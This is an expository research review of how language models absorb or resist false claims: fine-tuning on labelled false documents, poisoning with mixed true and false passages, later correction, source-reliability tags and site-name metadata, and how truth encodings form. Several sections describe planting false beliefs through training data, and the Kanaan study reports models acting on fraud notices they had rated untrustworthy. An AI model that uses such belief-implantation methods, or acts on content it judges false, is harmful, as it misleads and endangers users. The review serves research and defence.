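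Neither the conversational format nor the instruction to pretend was enough by itself to prevent belief in the plausible claims. Training on conversations with an ordinary warning still implanted them. At the top of documents, the instruction to pretend completely prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially reduced belief on one of the harder tests, but training still implanted some plausible claims.

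Slocum and colleagues suggest that the changes from training "get routed to a roleplay-like portion of the model's cognition" and do not affect how it ordinarily answers questions. If this is right, how a model treats a text matters more than whether it can detect that the text is false.

A simpler explanation may be that training has less to change when the prompt fully describes the invented world and tells the model to go along with it, because the model can then already predict many of the assistant's answers. Slocum and colleagues found separately that such a prompt, without any training, was enough to make a model answer direct questions as if the claim were true.

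However, the longer warnings also summarized the claim and didn't prevent belief. Perhaps the instruction to pretend made the difference by telling the model what kind of answer to expect. Comparing how well the model predicted the text under each type of label would help separate the two explanations.

### Mixing true and false accounts

In the experiments with warnings, every document about the cake still gave the wrong temperature. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) instead varied the share of false text. They trained models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some passages gave the right answer (the cheetah) and others a plausible wrong one (the tiger). None of the passages had labels.

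When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half the passages were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The paper's abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false passages, which doesn't match these results.

Typically, another 25–35% of the answers matched neither option. Of the remaining answers, roughly 7–14% were false when 10% of the passages were false, and 36–51% were false when half the passages were. The models thus came fairly close to reproducing the mix of true and false passages they had read, as one would expect from a good predictor. Their earlier knowledge that cheetahs are faster than tigers seems to have given them only limited protection.

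Not all of the "false" passages were false. One generated news story, meant to teach the models that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck, describes a street hockey tournament, where players do use a ball. But such passages are unlikely to explain the pattern across all 52 facts.

Churina and colleagues also looked at which answer the model favoured at each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. It favoured false answers mainly in the last third of the layers. In the cheetah example, the earlier layers favoured the right answer and the later ones switched to "tiger". This suggests that some of the original knowledge may survive training on falsehoods, which would be encouraging for attempts to correct them.

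### Correcting a false belief afterwards

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and later tried to undo the harm. They also trained a matching set of models on the same text with the true capitals, to separate the effect of falsehood from that of extra training.

They tested the models with direct questions and with a game. The game uses eight cards with the names of cities, one of which is the capital of a given country. The model answers seven questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, and one wrong answer isn't enough to change which card it picks.

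After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. But their answers led to the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. The models had apparently absorbed the false claims much less deeply than the direct comparisons suggested. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding about variety, because a thousand short statements of the same fact give a model little practice in using it.

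In one version of the attempted correction, researchers trained a Qwen model on false statements in place of the true ones, then trained it on the true statements. Afterwards it preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but in the game it chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that received the same correction without first learning the falsehoods scored 88.4%.

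The model seems to have lost the ability to answer this kind of true-or-false question, rather than to have kept a hidden belief that the capital was Berlin. It chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and it answered "true" about half the time, both when the right answer was "true" and when it was "false".

The correction itself was probably part of the problem. Tian and Rizoiu compared it with an equal amount of further training on text that left out the countries in question. Relative to that training, the correction lowered the accuracy of the previously misled models by 27 to 72 percentage points more than it lowered the accuracy of the others. But further training that leaves out a falsehood doesn't remove it from the model either. In a related experiment, the number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 during such training.

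The model did much better when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Accuracy in the game was 88.8% before the correction and 82.7% after it, and the model preferred the right capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons. For most well-known facts, web text resembles this second version more than the first. So the failure in the first version, which Tian and Rizoiu found in one model over three runs, may be weak evidence about ordinary pretraining.

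They also tested real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had claimed there were more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained models on the posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, and then asked the models for summaries and opinions about the fires.

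Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on the corrected versions and 1 after neutral text. Accurate text about the same story thus seems to do little harm. Only 7 of the 15 false answers included the number 183. In a further experiment, passages that gave the true figure of 24 but used the phrase "arrests for arson" still led to false claims about arrests in 58% of answers. Correcting only the number would therefore leave the more important error, the claim about arrests, in place.

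### Teaching models to reject falsehoods

Developers could also train a model to correct false claims. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, collected 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had found false and paired each with a correction. They fine-tuned four chat models on a mix of these pairs and 30,609 questions with truthful answers, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples.

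The average rejection rate for 200 false claims that weren't in the training data rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. A model whose training covered only health claims rejected 84.2% of other false health claims but 61.8% of false political claims. This suggests that it learned something more general than the individual corrections.

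It's less clear that the models got better at telling true from false. Every claim that came with a correction was false, so a model could have learned to reject anything presented as a claim. The obvious control would have been a test with true claims in the same format. Raza and colleagues recognise the risk of excessive refusal but leave it to future work. They also compare the trained models with the original ones, but not with models trained only on the truthful examples.

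Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback directly in *Beyond Belief*. They gave five models false notices, such as fraudulent requests for payment, along with matching genuine ones. The models first rated how credible each notice was, and were then asked to act on it with simulated tools. After rating a false notice as untrustworthy, they still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

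A warning in the prompt significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. In another model, the warning reduced harmful actions only from 99% to 97%. These results are for warnings in the prompt, so they don't show whether a similar warning would protect a model during training. They show that a model can recognise a false text and still act on it, much as Slocum's models recognised false documents and still learned from them.

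Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the proper action. Because the training included both kinds, a model could not do well by refusing everything. The fine-tuned models carried out fewer harmful actions when tested on real scams and debunked claims, but the protection was weaker when they didn't have to rate credibility first.

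### How closely does this resemble pretraining?

Slocum and colleagues used a plausible number of documents, slightly fewer than the 46,000 in Dolma that Jia and colleagues estimate support a link between vaccines and autism. But at 500 tokens each, those 46,000 documents would make up less than 0.001% of Dolma's tokens, and about twice as many documents there oppose the claim. In the fine-tuning experiments, half of the documents were false and none opposed the false claims.

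Such concentrated training has side effects that pretraining presumably doesn't. Slocum and colleagues found that, without precautions, the implanted claim appeared in their models' answers to loosely related questions. The change in a model's activations revealed the topic of the false documents even when the model was processing unrelated web pages. Mixing in ordinary web pages or putting a special tag at the start of each synthetic document reduced these effects, but neither removed them completely.

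The synthetic documents also agree with each other far more than false statements on the web usually do. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that if the errors are varied, a model can favour a correct answer just by reproducing the frequencies in its training data. Suppose half the documents give the right answer and the other half are split evenly between five wrong ones. The right answer then has a probability of 50% and each wrong one only 10%. This advantage disappears when all the wrong documents give the same answer, so Slocum's documents are a better model of a popular conspiracy theory than of scattered mistakes.

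Because of these differences, the experiments probably exaggerate how easily a model would learn a labelled falsehood as fact during pretraining. But when Slocum and colleagues gave Llama the labelled documents, it had already been pretrained on a vast amount of text with disclaimers, retractions and fiction labels. It had learned what these mean well enough to explain that the documents were false, but this ability did little to prevent it from learning the plausible claims in them.

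## How models learn which sources to trust

The apparent credibility of Slocum's documents made little difference, but nothing in them showed which sources were reliable. People usually learn this from experience. Someone who has often found errors in a tabloid may remember its next headline without believing it. A language model might learn something similar if a marker in its training text, such as a web address, regularly appeared with claims that other text supports.

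### Two meaningless tags

In *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns which sources to trust, using markers that had no prior meaning to it. They later named the effect implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how much to learn from a text although the training objective doesn't include this.

The experiment covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, such as when the person was born. For most of these people, a random string replaced the name, so a training example might read "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". Separate examples, called definitions, linked the strings to names. One definition might read "Qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag made of random letters. In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions used two tags, a reliable one that always came with the right name and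 an unreliable one that always came with a wrong name. In the second stage, the model read only definitions of new strings.

| Stage | People | Tag | Name in the definition | Answers about the person in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Reliable | Fits the answers | Yes |
| 1 | 1,000 | Unreliable | Contradicts the answers | Yes |
| 2 | 400 | Reliable | Nothing to compare it with | No |
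| 2 | 400 | Unreliable | Nothing to compare it with | No |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the other 1,200 people for comparison. They then asked the model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, about the strings from the second stage. Over 20 runs, each with new strings and tags, the model's answers matched the definition more often when the definition had the reliable tag. The gap was larger when they asked only for the name behind the string.

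The model could predict the definitions equally well with either tag, so it had apparently memorised both kinds but used one kind more when it answered questions.

The model was only partly protected from wrong definitions. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on strings with a wrong definition than on strings with no definition. It had learned some of the wrong names even though five training answers about each string contradicted them.

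The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When the tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they mattered more than the answers, and the model learned wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than right definitions with the unreliable one. If this carried over to the web, a model would tend to learn an encyclopedia's rare mistakes better than a bad forum's true statements.

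### How general is the effect?

The effect seems to need a fairly capable model. Only the larger GPT-Neo models showed it, and on a harder set of questions about books and films, only the largest did. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 showed it too. The paper also counts a T5 model, which has a different architecture, as a replication, but the results in the appendix are less definite. In one test, T5's accuracy was falling while the effect seemed to appear, and in another, no effect was visible.

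The effect depended on word order and was clear only when the name came last, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". When the name came before the string, the model learned to produce "xyz" from "Cleopatra" but not the reverse, a known weakness called the reversal curse. With the tag at the end, as in "xyz Cleopatra qwerty", the effect was weaker on questions like those in training and absent when the researchers asked for the name. This makes sense because the model reads from left to right and has already predicted "Cleopatra" when it reaches the tag. Similarly, if a note at the foot of an article identifies it as satire, the model reaches the note only after predicting the article's text.

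The effect did not require pretraining. A small network trained from scratch on a numerical version of the task showed a weak but reliable effect, and so did an image classifier. In the numerical version, the definitions stopped making a difference once there were many more training questions about each string, because the model could then answer well without the definitions.

In another test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used words the model already knew, "is" and "is not", as the two tags. The model's answers about who a string stood for showed that it had learned more from the "is" statements, but its answers about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived, showed no such advantage. One might expect a model that has read "is not" many times in pretraining to do better.

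*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a separate experiment of the same kind, in which two sources make conflicting claims about what certain chatbots do, and examples of some of the chatbots' behaviour always agree with one source. The experiment tests whether the model follows that source about the other chatbots. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models did absorb more from the reliable source, and suggests that they infer its reliability as the best explanation of the examples they have seen. There seem to be no later direct replications, and neither experiment used the kind of text developers use to pretrain models.

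### Why a tag might change what training does

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, a summary from 2024, Krasheninnikov objects to explaining the result by saying that the model learned that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't". That would explain how the model reads a sentence containing the tag, but not why the tag's meaning would affect how the model updates. Slocum's results support this objection, since those models understood the warnings on their documents and still absorbed the plausible claims.

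Another explanation concerns gradients. The gradient for a training example lists how much the model's loss on that example would change with each parameter. A training step on a definition with gradient g_d changes the parameters by −η · g_d. If an answer about the same string has the gradient g_a, the loss on that answer changes by about

−η × (g_d · g_a).

When the product is positive, learning the definition also improves the answer, even though the answer isn't in the training text. This is the same reasoning as for the denied myth, applied to all the parameters rather than only the last layer.

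Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients between the first and second training stages. For new definitions with the reliable tag, the gradients pointed in more similar directions and were longer, both of which increase their dot product. This measurement shows where the effect comes from but doesn't explain very much, because the gradients almost have to be better aligned if a step on one kind of definition improves the answers more.

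The researchers suggest that the first stage produces this alignment because training on small random batches favours parameters for which the gradients of different examples agree. If so, the effect should weaken as the batches get larger. It did, and it practically disappeared when each step used nearly the whole dataset. But the models also became less accurate in general, so the test was inconclusive.

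The model might instead store the two kinds of definitions slightly differently and learn in the first stage to retrieve only the reliable kind. If so, its activations while it answers a question about "xyz" might reveal which tag came with "xyz". A simple classifier could detect the tag from these activations when the tag stood between the string and the name, but not when the tag came first, the order in which the effect was strong. The model therefore probably doesn't check the tag when it answers. It might still retrieve only reliable definitions and get something like noise for the rest, but the classifier should then have detected the difference.

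### Web addresses in pretraining

Developers normally discard a page's address before pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) instead put the site's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document for the first 90% of training. They didn't train the model to predict the name itself, and they left the names out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

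After training on 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored an average of 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. On TruthfulQA, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but this rise could easily be chance, because there was only one training run per method and at most 1,000 questions per test.

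Gao and colleagues then replaced every site name with a random string, and the average stayed at 56.7%. Short descriptions of each document's topic worked nearly as well (56.6%), while endings such as "org" were less useful (56.2%). So the names seem to help mainly by showing which documents belong together. This fits the experiment with random tags, which also had no meaning of their own.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that it may only organise the text better, without learning which groups of documents are good. Their tests can't separate these explanations, because none compares how well the model learns claims from good sites with how well it learns claims from bad ones.

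The names also changed how the finished model answered. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of the anonymous forum 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. The model may associate trivia sites with correct answers, or it may just have learned that their pages look like quizzes.

Later studies found that the benefit depends on the setup. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, put full web addresses before educational web pages. When the test prompt included five worked examples, their model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Without examples, there was almost no difference. They also tried the method of Gao and colleagues and got the same average score as with ordinary training (46.7%), perhaps because they used different data and tests.

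Rough labels for a page's kind or quality, including quality scores in three grades, made no real difference. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used the same quality scores to one decimal place, and the model learned about as fast as it did with addresses. Combining the two gave no further benefit.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also tested labels for the 24 page formats of Wettig and colleagues. One of these formats is creative writing, so a model has already been trained with a kind of fiction label. These labels made the model's output easier to steer but didn't improve its test scores. The tests covered general knowledge, and the training data, a collection of educational pages, presumably contained few stories, so the results don't show whether the model absorbed less from labelled stories.

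Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sequences of symbols from 32 combinations of artificial grammar rules. For some models, half the training sequences had labels identifying some or all of the rules. The models then had to complete unlabelled sequences.

| Labels in training | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 25 symbols |
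|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 82% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 83% |

The models trained with detailed labels were much worse at working out the rules from a short beginning, presumably because the labels had so often made this unnecessary. Similarly, a model trained on satire with every joke labelled might be worse at recognising a short unlabelled joke, though artificial grammars are only weak evidence for this.

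At least one developer has used such labels to train a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the open model of the same name, describes starting each pretraining text with a line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. One content type is "book", which would apply to a novel as well as a textbook.

### Sources in the prompt

A model may also need to judge sources while it is answering, for example when it searches the web. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models ignore untrustworthy sources in this situation. They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, imitating sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Reddit and a fan fiction site, and labelled each with its supposed web address. They prompted the models to discard untrustworthy documents.

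The model was given three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the model was supposed to answer "I don't know". In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one gave slightly different figures. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything that appeared only in the unreliable document. The table gives the failure rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document came from *Britannica*.

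| Model | Story is the only source | Story contradicts *Britannica* | Summary with both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The models could identify the better sources when asked, and the best models usually chose *Britannica* over the story. They had far more trouble ignoring the story when no other source answered the question. In one case, Gemini's reasoning described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source", but its summary mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" found only in the story.

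The documents were synthetic, and the models sometimes treated the subjects as possibly invented. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used real news articles, adding contradictory details such as the colour of a politician's shirt. But results were generally worse with these articles, probably because reliable and unreliable news stories look more alike than an encyclopedia and a forum do.

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and their successors don't seem to have published scores. Related work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. In one example from *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to combine four sources, one of which reported an impossible confidence interval. The model pointed out the error but still endorsed the source. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a new benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates misjudging a source from failing to act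 on a correct judgement.

Models prefer some sources to others. All the models tested in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) preferred information with a named source to information without one. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others. Their preferences among the eight outlets studied partly match the ratings of the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

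Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that models judge sources mainly by style, because pretraining data seldom includes where a text comes from. *Trust, but Don't Verify* offers some support. Using classifiers similar to truth probes, it reports a signal in two open models for whether a study's methods seemed sound, and this signal carried over from one subject to another. It reports no comparable signal for whether the study's statistics were possible.

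### What fiction and satire markers would need

The random tags worked because other training text repeatedly showed which tag came with the right names. Web text provides little evidence of this kind about fiction. Most of what a novelist invents concerns people who don't exist, and no other text contradicts it. When other text mentions the characters, it usually agrees with the story. Reviews, quizzes and film summaries all put Holmes in Baker Street, so a model that has learned the stories will predict those texts better. In the experiments, the model learned which definitions helped it predict other text, and a fictional claim can do that without being true.

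When a novel's claims can be checked against other text, they are often true. Suppose a realistic novel contains 100 statements about London that a model could compare with other pages, and 95 of them are right. By the standard of the experiment, "a novel" would then be a marker of reliability. To learn which of the novel's claims to trust, a model would have to separate what the novelist invented from the real setting, which it can't do with a single level of trust for each source.

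Satire should be easier, because it makes false claims about real people that often conflict with news reports. A fact-check that names the satirical site behind a false story would be especially useful. But satire usually imitates the style of news, so the site's name may be the only clear marker, and ordinary pretraining removes it. Putting the name before the text would restore that marker in the position where Krasheninnikov's tags worked. Fan and colleagues repeat the label on every piece of a long document, so even the ninth chapter, separated from its title page, would be labeled.

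Sites that promote the same conspiracy theory repeat one another's claims, so a model that learns one site's claims can better predict the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that such "consistent-seeming support" could lead models to trust the wrong sources.

One way to test these ideas is to pretrain a model on pages labeled with their site names and plant invented claims on two groups of sites. Other pages would confirm the first group's claims and contradict the second's. Later in training, both groups would include new claims that appear on no other page. If the model treated more of the first group's new claims as true, implicit meta-learning would have occurred in something close to ordinary pretraining. Using a model the size of Gao's would keep the cost down, but a negative result would be hard to interpret because the smaller models in the original experiments often failed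 to show the effect.

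## How a distinction between true and false can form in training

Tags and site names can help a model distinguish reliable texts from unreliable ones, but most pretraining text has no such markers. The claims in a passage might also indicate how reliable it is. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

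The truth co-occurrence hypothesis (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*) holds that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model can predict the next token better by inferring whether a passage is truthful, even if nobody labels any statement as false. The argument from endorsement relied on what writers say about a claim, but here the model only has to compare the claim with what it has already learned.

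### Groups of similar sources

The hypothesis builds on an earlier one from *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). No source is right about everything, so imitating a single trustworthy source can't give a model a general notion of truth. Joshi and colleagues propose that models group sources by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A group whose members are mostly right forms a "truthful persona". The model can infer from a prompt which persona is probably writing, and continue the text as that persona would.

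Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model, with questions from TruthfulQA. Before the model began to answer, a simple classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier was better than chance but far from reliable, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of about 65%. Joshi and colleagues think the classifier probably detected the question's style or a false assumption in the question.

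They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the rest, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, although the two sets of questions had no facts in common. Training on false answers reduced it to 10%, and training on ordinary quiz questions didn't raise it. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning made the model adopt a truthful persona it had already learned. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so the model could have improved just by learning to say "no" more often. On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31%, so its effect seems more general.

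Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on invented arithmetic to connect personas with training data. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. The equations came from several "agents", each with its own marker. In one version of the data, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent used the true meanings for a different set of operators.

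In the test, the network completed equations in which an agent used an operator that the network had never seen that agent use. After training on the first version of the data, it completed them truthfully for truthful agents and untruthfully for untruthful ones. After training on the second, its completions showed no clear pattern, although the training data had included the true meaning of every operator.

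However, nothing in the equations distinguished a true meaning from a false one except the number of agents who used it. The experiment shows that a network can group sources that agree with one another, but not that it can identify which group is right.

### What it is worth to know that a passage is true

Ravfogel and colleagues used training data without styles or source markers. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from all |A| attributes, which might give "France Tokyo Peru Oslo".

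Suppose a network has memorised every correct attribute and has to predict the last token. If it has correctly classified the passage as true, it can predict the answer with certainty. If it has correctly classified the passage as false, it can only spread its probability evenly over the list. If it can't classify the passage, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest. The table shows the network's surprisal in bits for each case, ignoring the small chance that a random attribute is correct.

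| Passage | How often | Surprisal if the network knows | Surprisal if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | ρ | 0 | −log₂ ρ |
| False | 1 − ρ | log₂ \|A\| | log₂ \|A\| − log₂(1 − ρ) |

Subtracting the third column from the fourth and averaging over the two kinds of passage gives the saving from knowing:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. It is 1 bit when half the passages are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Most of the 0.08 bits comes from the rare false passages, which save about 6.6 bits each, compared with 0.014 for a true passage.

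The network can get nearly all of this saving because, when the list of attributes is long, the first pair almost always shows which kind of passage it is reading. But the calculation also assumes that the two pairs are either both true or both false. If the truth of one were independent of the other, knowing whether the first was true would save nothing.

### How a network can detect a mismatch

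Ravfogel and colleagues then examined how a very simple network computes the distinction. Its single layer applies a matrix W to each token and averages the results. A normalisation step, which most language models also have in some form, then rescales the activations to a fixed length.

After training, W had a clear pattern. When the network reads "France", W adds a push towards predicting "Paris" and subtracts the representation of "France". When it reads "Paris", W adds the representation of "France" and subtracts the push towards "Paris". For a subject x followed by an attribute y, the sum is

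W(e_x + e_y) = −α₁e_x + α₂e_s + β₁u_a − β₂u_y.

Here e is a token's representation as input, and u is the direction that raises its score as a prediction. The correct attribute of x is a, and s is the subject that y really belongs to. The four coefficients are positive. In a true pair, s is x and a is y, so the terms cancel, and they cancel completely if all the coefficients are equal. The false pair "France Tokyo" leaves four terms, which subtract "France", add "Japan", raise the score of "Paris" and lower the score of "Tokyo".

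An example with all coefficients equal to 1 shows the effect of normalisation. At the attribute, the activations contain the token itself and its position, each with length 1. Averaging over two tokens halves the four remainders. The total length is therefore √2, or 1.41, for a true pair and, with the remainders, √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3, or 1.73, for a false one. Normalisation divides everything by this length, so the position component becomes 0.71 in a true pair and 0.58 in a false one. A cut-off of 0.65 on this component separates true from false.

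Without normalisation, no linear classifier could separate the true pairs from the false ones. Each pair's activations would be the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the attribute, so "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" together would have the same total as "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". The two sets' linear scores would also have equal totals, so the classifier couldn't put both true pairs above the cut-off and both false pairs below it.

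The same step makes the network less confident after a false pair. The activation vector is longer than after a true pair, so dividing by its length shrinks the scores for the next attribute and flattens the probabilities. "France" also still raises the score for "Paris", so after "France Tokyo Peru" the network gives "Paris" and "Lima" equal scores.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a few large training steps are enough to produce this pattern in W. It appears even when ρ is 1, meaning the network is trained only on true passages. The distinction is then a by-product of how the network stores facts, and has nothing to do with falsehoods appearing together. The result changed when the network could also learn which earlier tokens to attend to. Trained only on true passages, it learned to ignore the first pair, and no distinction formed. The distinction did form when one passage in a thousand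 was false. So the hypothesis does seem to matter for the more realistic network, which keeps attending to the first pair only if doing so improves its predictions.

### Facts first, then the difference

The main experiment with the flexible network had 512 subjects, and 99% of the passages were true. The network memorised the facts within 1,000 training steps, and by then it gave the correct attribute a probability of almost 1 in every passage, including the false ones. A linear classifier suddenly became able to separate true passages from false ones, but only after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network's predictions became less confident after a false pair.

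This order makes sense because the network can't detect a mismatch until it has stored something to compare the pair with. The delay also fits the small saving of 0.08 bits. When the researchers made false passages rarer, which reduces the saving further, the distinction took longer to appear.

The same two phases appeared in small transformers trained on real sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts with false variants. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work. Probes on large models have often found a truth direction that works across many subjects, and results from models trained on one kind of fact can't explain that.

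The researchers also tested a more realistic case, Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from throughout its pretraining. They put either true or false statements before a final factual statement and measured how often the model completed the final statement correctly. They also measured how much more uncertain the model was after false statements than after true ones, using the entropy of its prediction. Finally, they measured how well a probe could distinguish true contexts from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

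| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases here, because the extra uncertainty keeps growing after memorisation has levelled off. But the phases are hard to distinguish in the measurements. By step 20,000, the model had reached about three quarters of its final rate of correct completions, and the probe had made nearly four fifths of its total gain. The researchers suggest that the phases blur because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the distinction in Pythia, where it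 emerges gradually over many layers. The cancellation in the simple network is therefore one way such a distinction can form, but probably not how it formed in Pythia.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) used fine-tuning to teach eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models could usually tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer. In the simple network, recall came first and the distinction between true and false came much later. The two results don't strictly conflict, since Davidson and colleagues started with pretrained models that could already judge answers, and measured their replies rather than their activations. But the fine-tuning results suggest that a model can recognise a wrong answer before it can recite the fact.

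### Does a false context make a model doubt what it knows?

The hypothesis predicts that false statements lower a pretrained model's confidence in what comes next. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using statements about which language someone speaks. After two false statements, the model assigned the correct language in the third a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones.

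They also calculated the average difference between the model's activations for true and false statements and added three times that difference to the activations in one layer. This tended to make the correct language more likely again, even after a false context. So the direction of that difference influences what the model predicts.

However, all the statements concerned the same relation. Two statements in a row that name the wrong language are good evidence that the text assigns languages wrongly, and a model could detect that pattern without distinguishing true from false in general. Putting false statements about geography or medicine before the one about language would test the hypothesis better. The added direction might also represent confidence in stored facts, as it does in the simple network.

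### Do falsehoods really appear together?

All of this depends on whether false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence in the dataset from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which each event in a text is labelled by how certain it is that the event took place. Among 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

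The clustering is statistically clear but weak. When one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is also certain-false rises from about 2.1% to 4.3%. By the same reasoning as before, knowing one label would save only about 0.0003 bits in predicting another. If the labels in an article always agreed, as they do in the artificial data, the saving would be about 0.15 bits, or about 500 times as much. A model can combine evidence from many statements, and the average article has about 24 labelled events, but the incentive is still far smaller than in the experiments.

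A more serious problem is that the "certain-false" label marks events that an article denies, while the hypothesis concerns falsehoods that a text asserts. Li and colleagues told annotators to go only by the text, not by outside knowledge. An event counts as certain-false if the text makes clear that it didn't happen. In one of their examples, a train driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time", so the stopping is certain-false, although the sentence itself is presumably true.

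The articles are unlikely to assert many falsehoods, given their source. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the underlying collection, identifies them as the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles. About a third concern military conflicts. Even an accurate article about a failed siege will mention several things that didn't happen.

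Some of the clustering may come from the annotation rules. If an event didn't happen, one rule also labels as certain-false every event that the article presents as a precondition for it. This tends to produce several certain-false labels in the same article, though the logic is doubtful, since an army can reach a city without capturing it. A single denial can also produce several of these labels, as in "the troops never reached or attacked the town".

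So these figures suggest only that reports of things that didn't happen appear together, not that false assertions do. A model trained on this pattern might learn to track denial rather than falsehood, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) does report that truth probes on a model's early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative.

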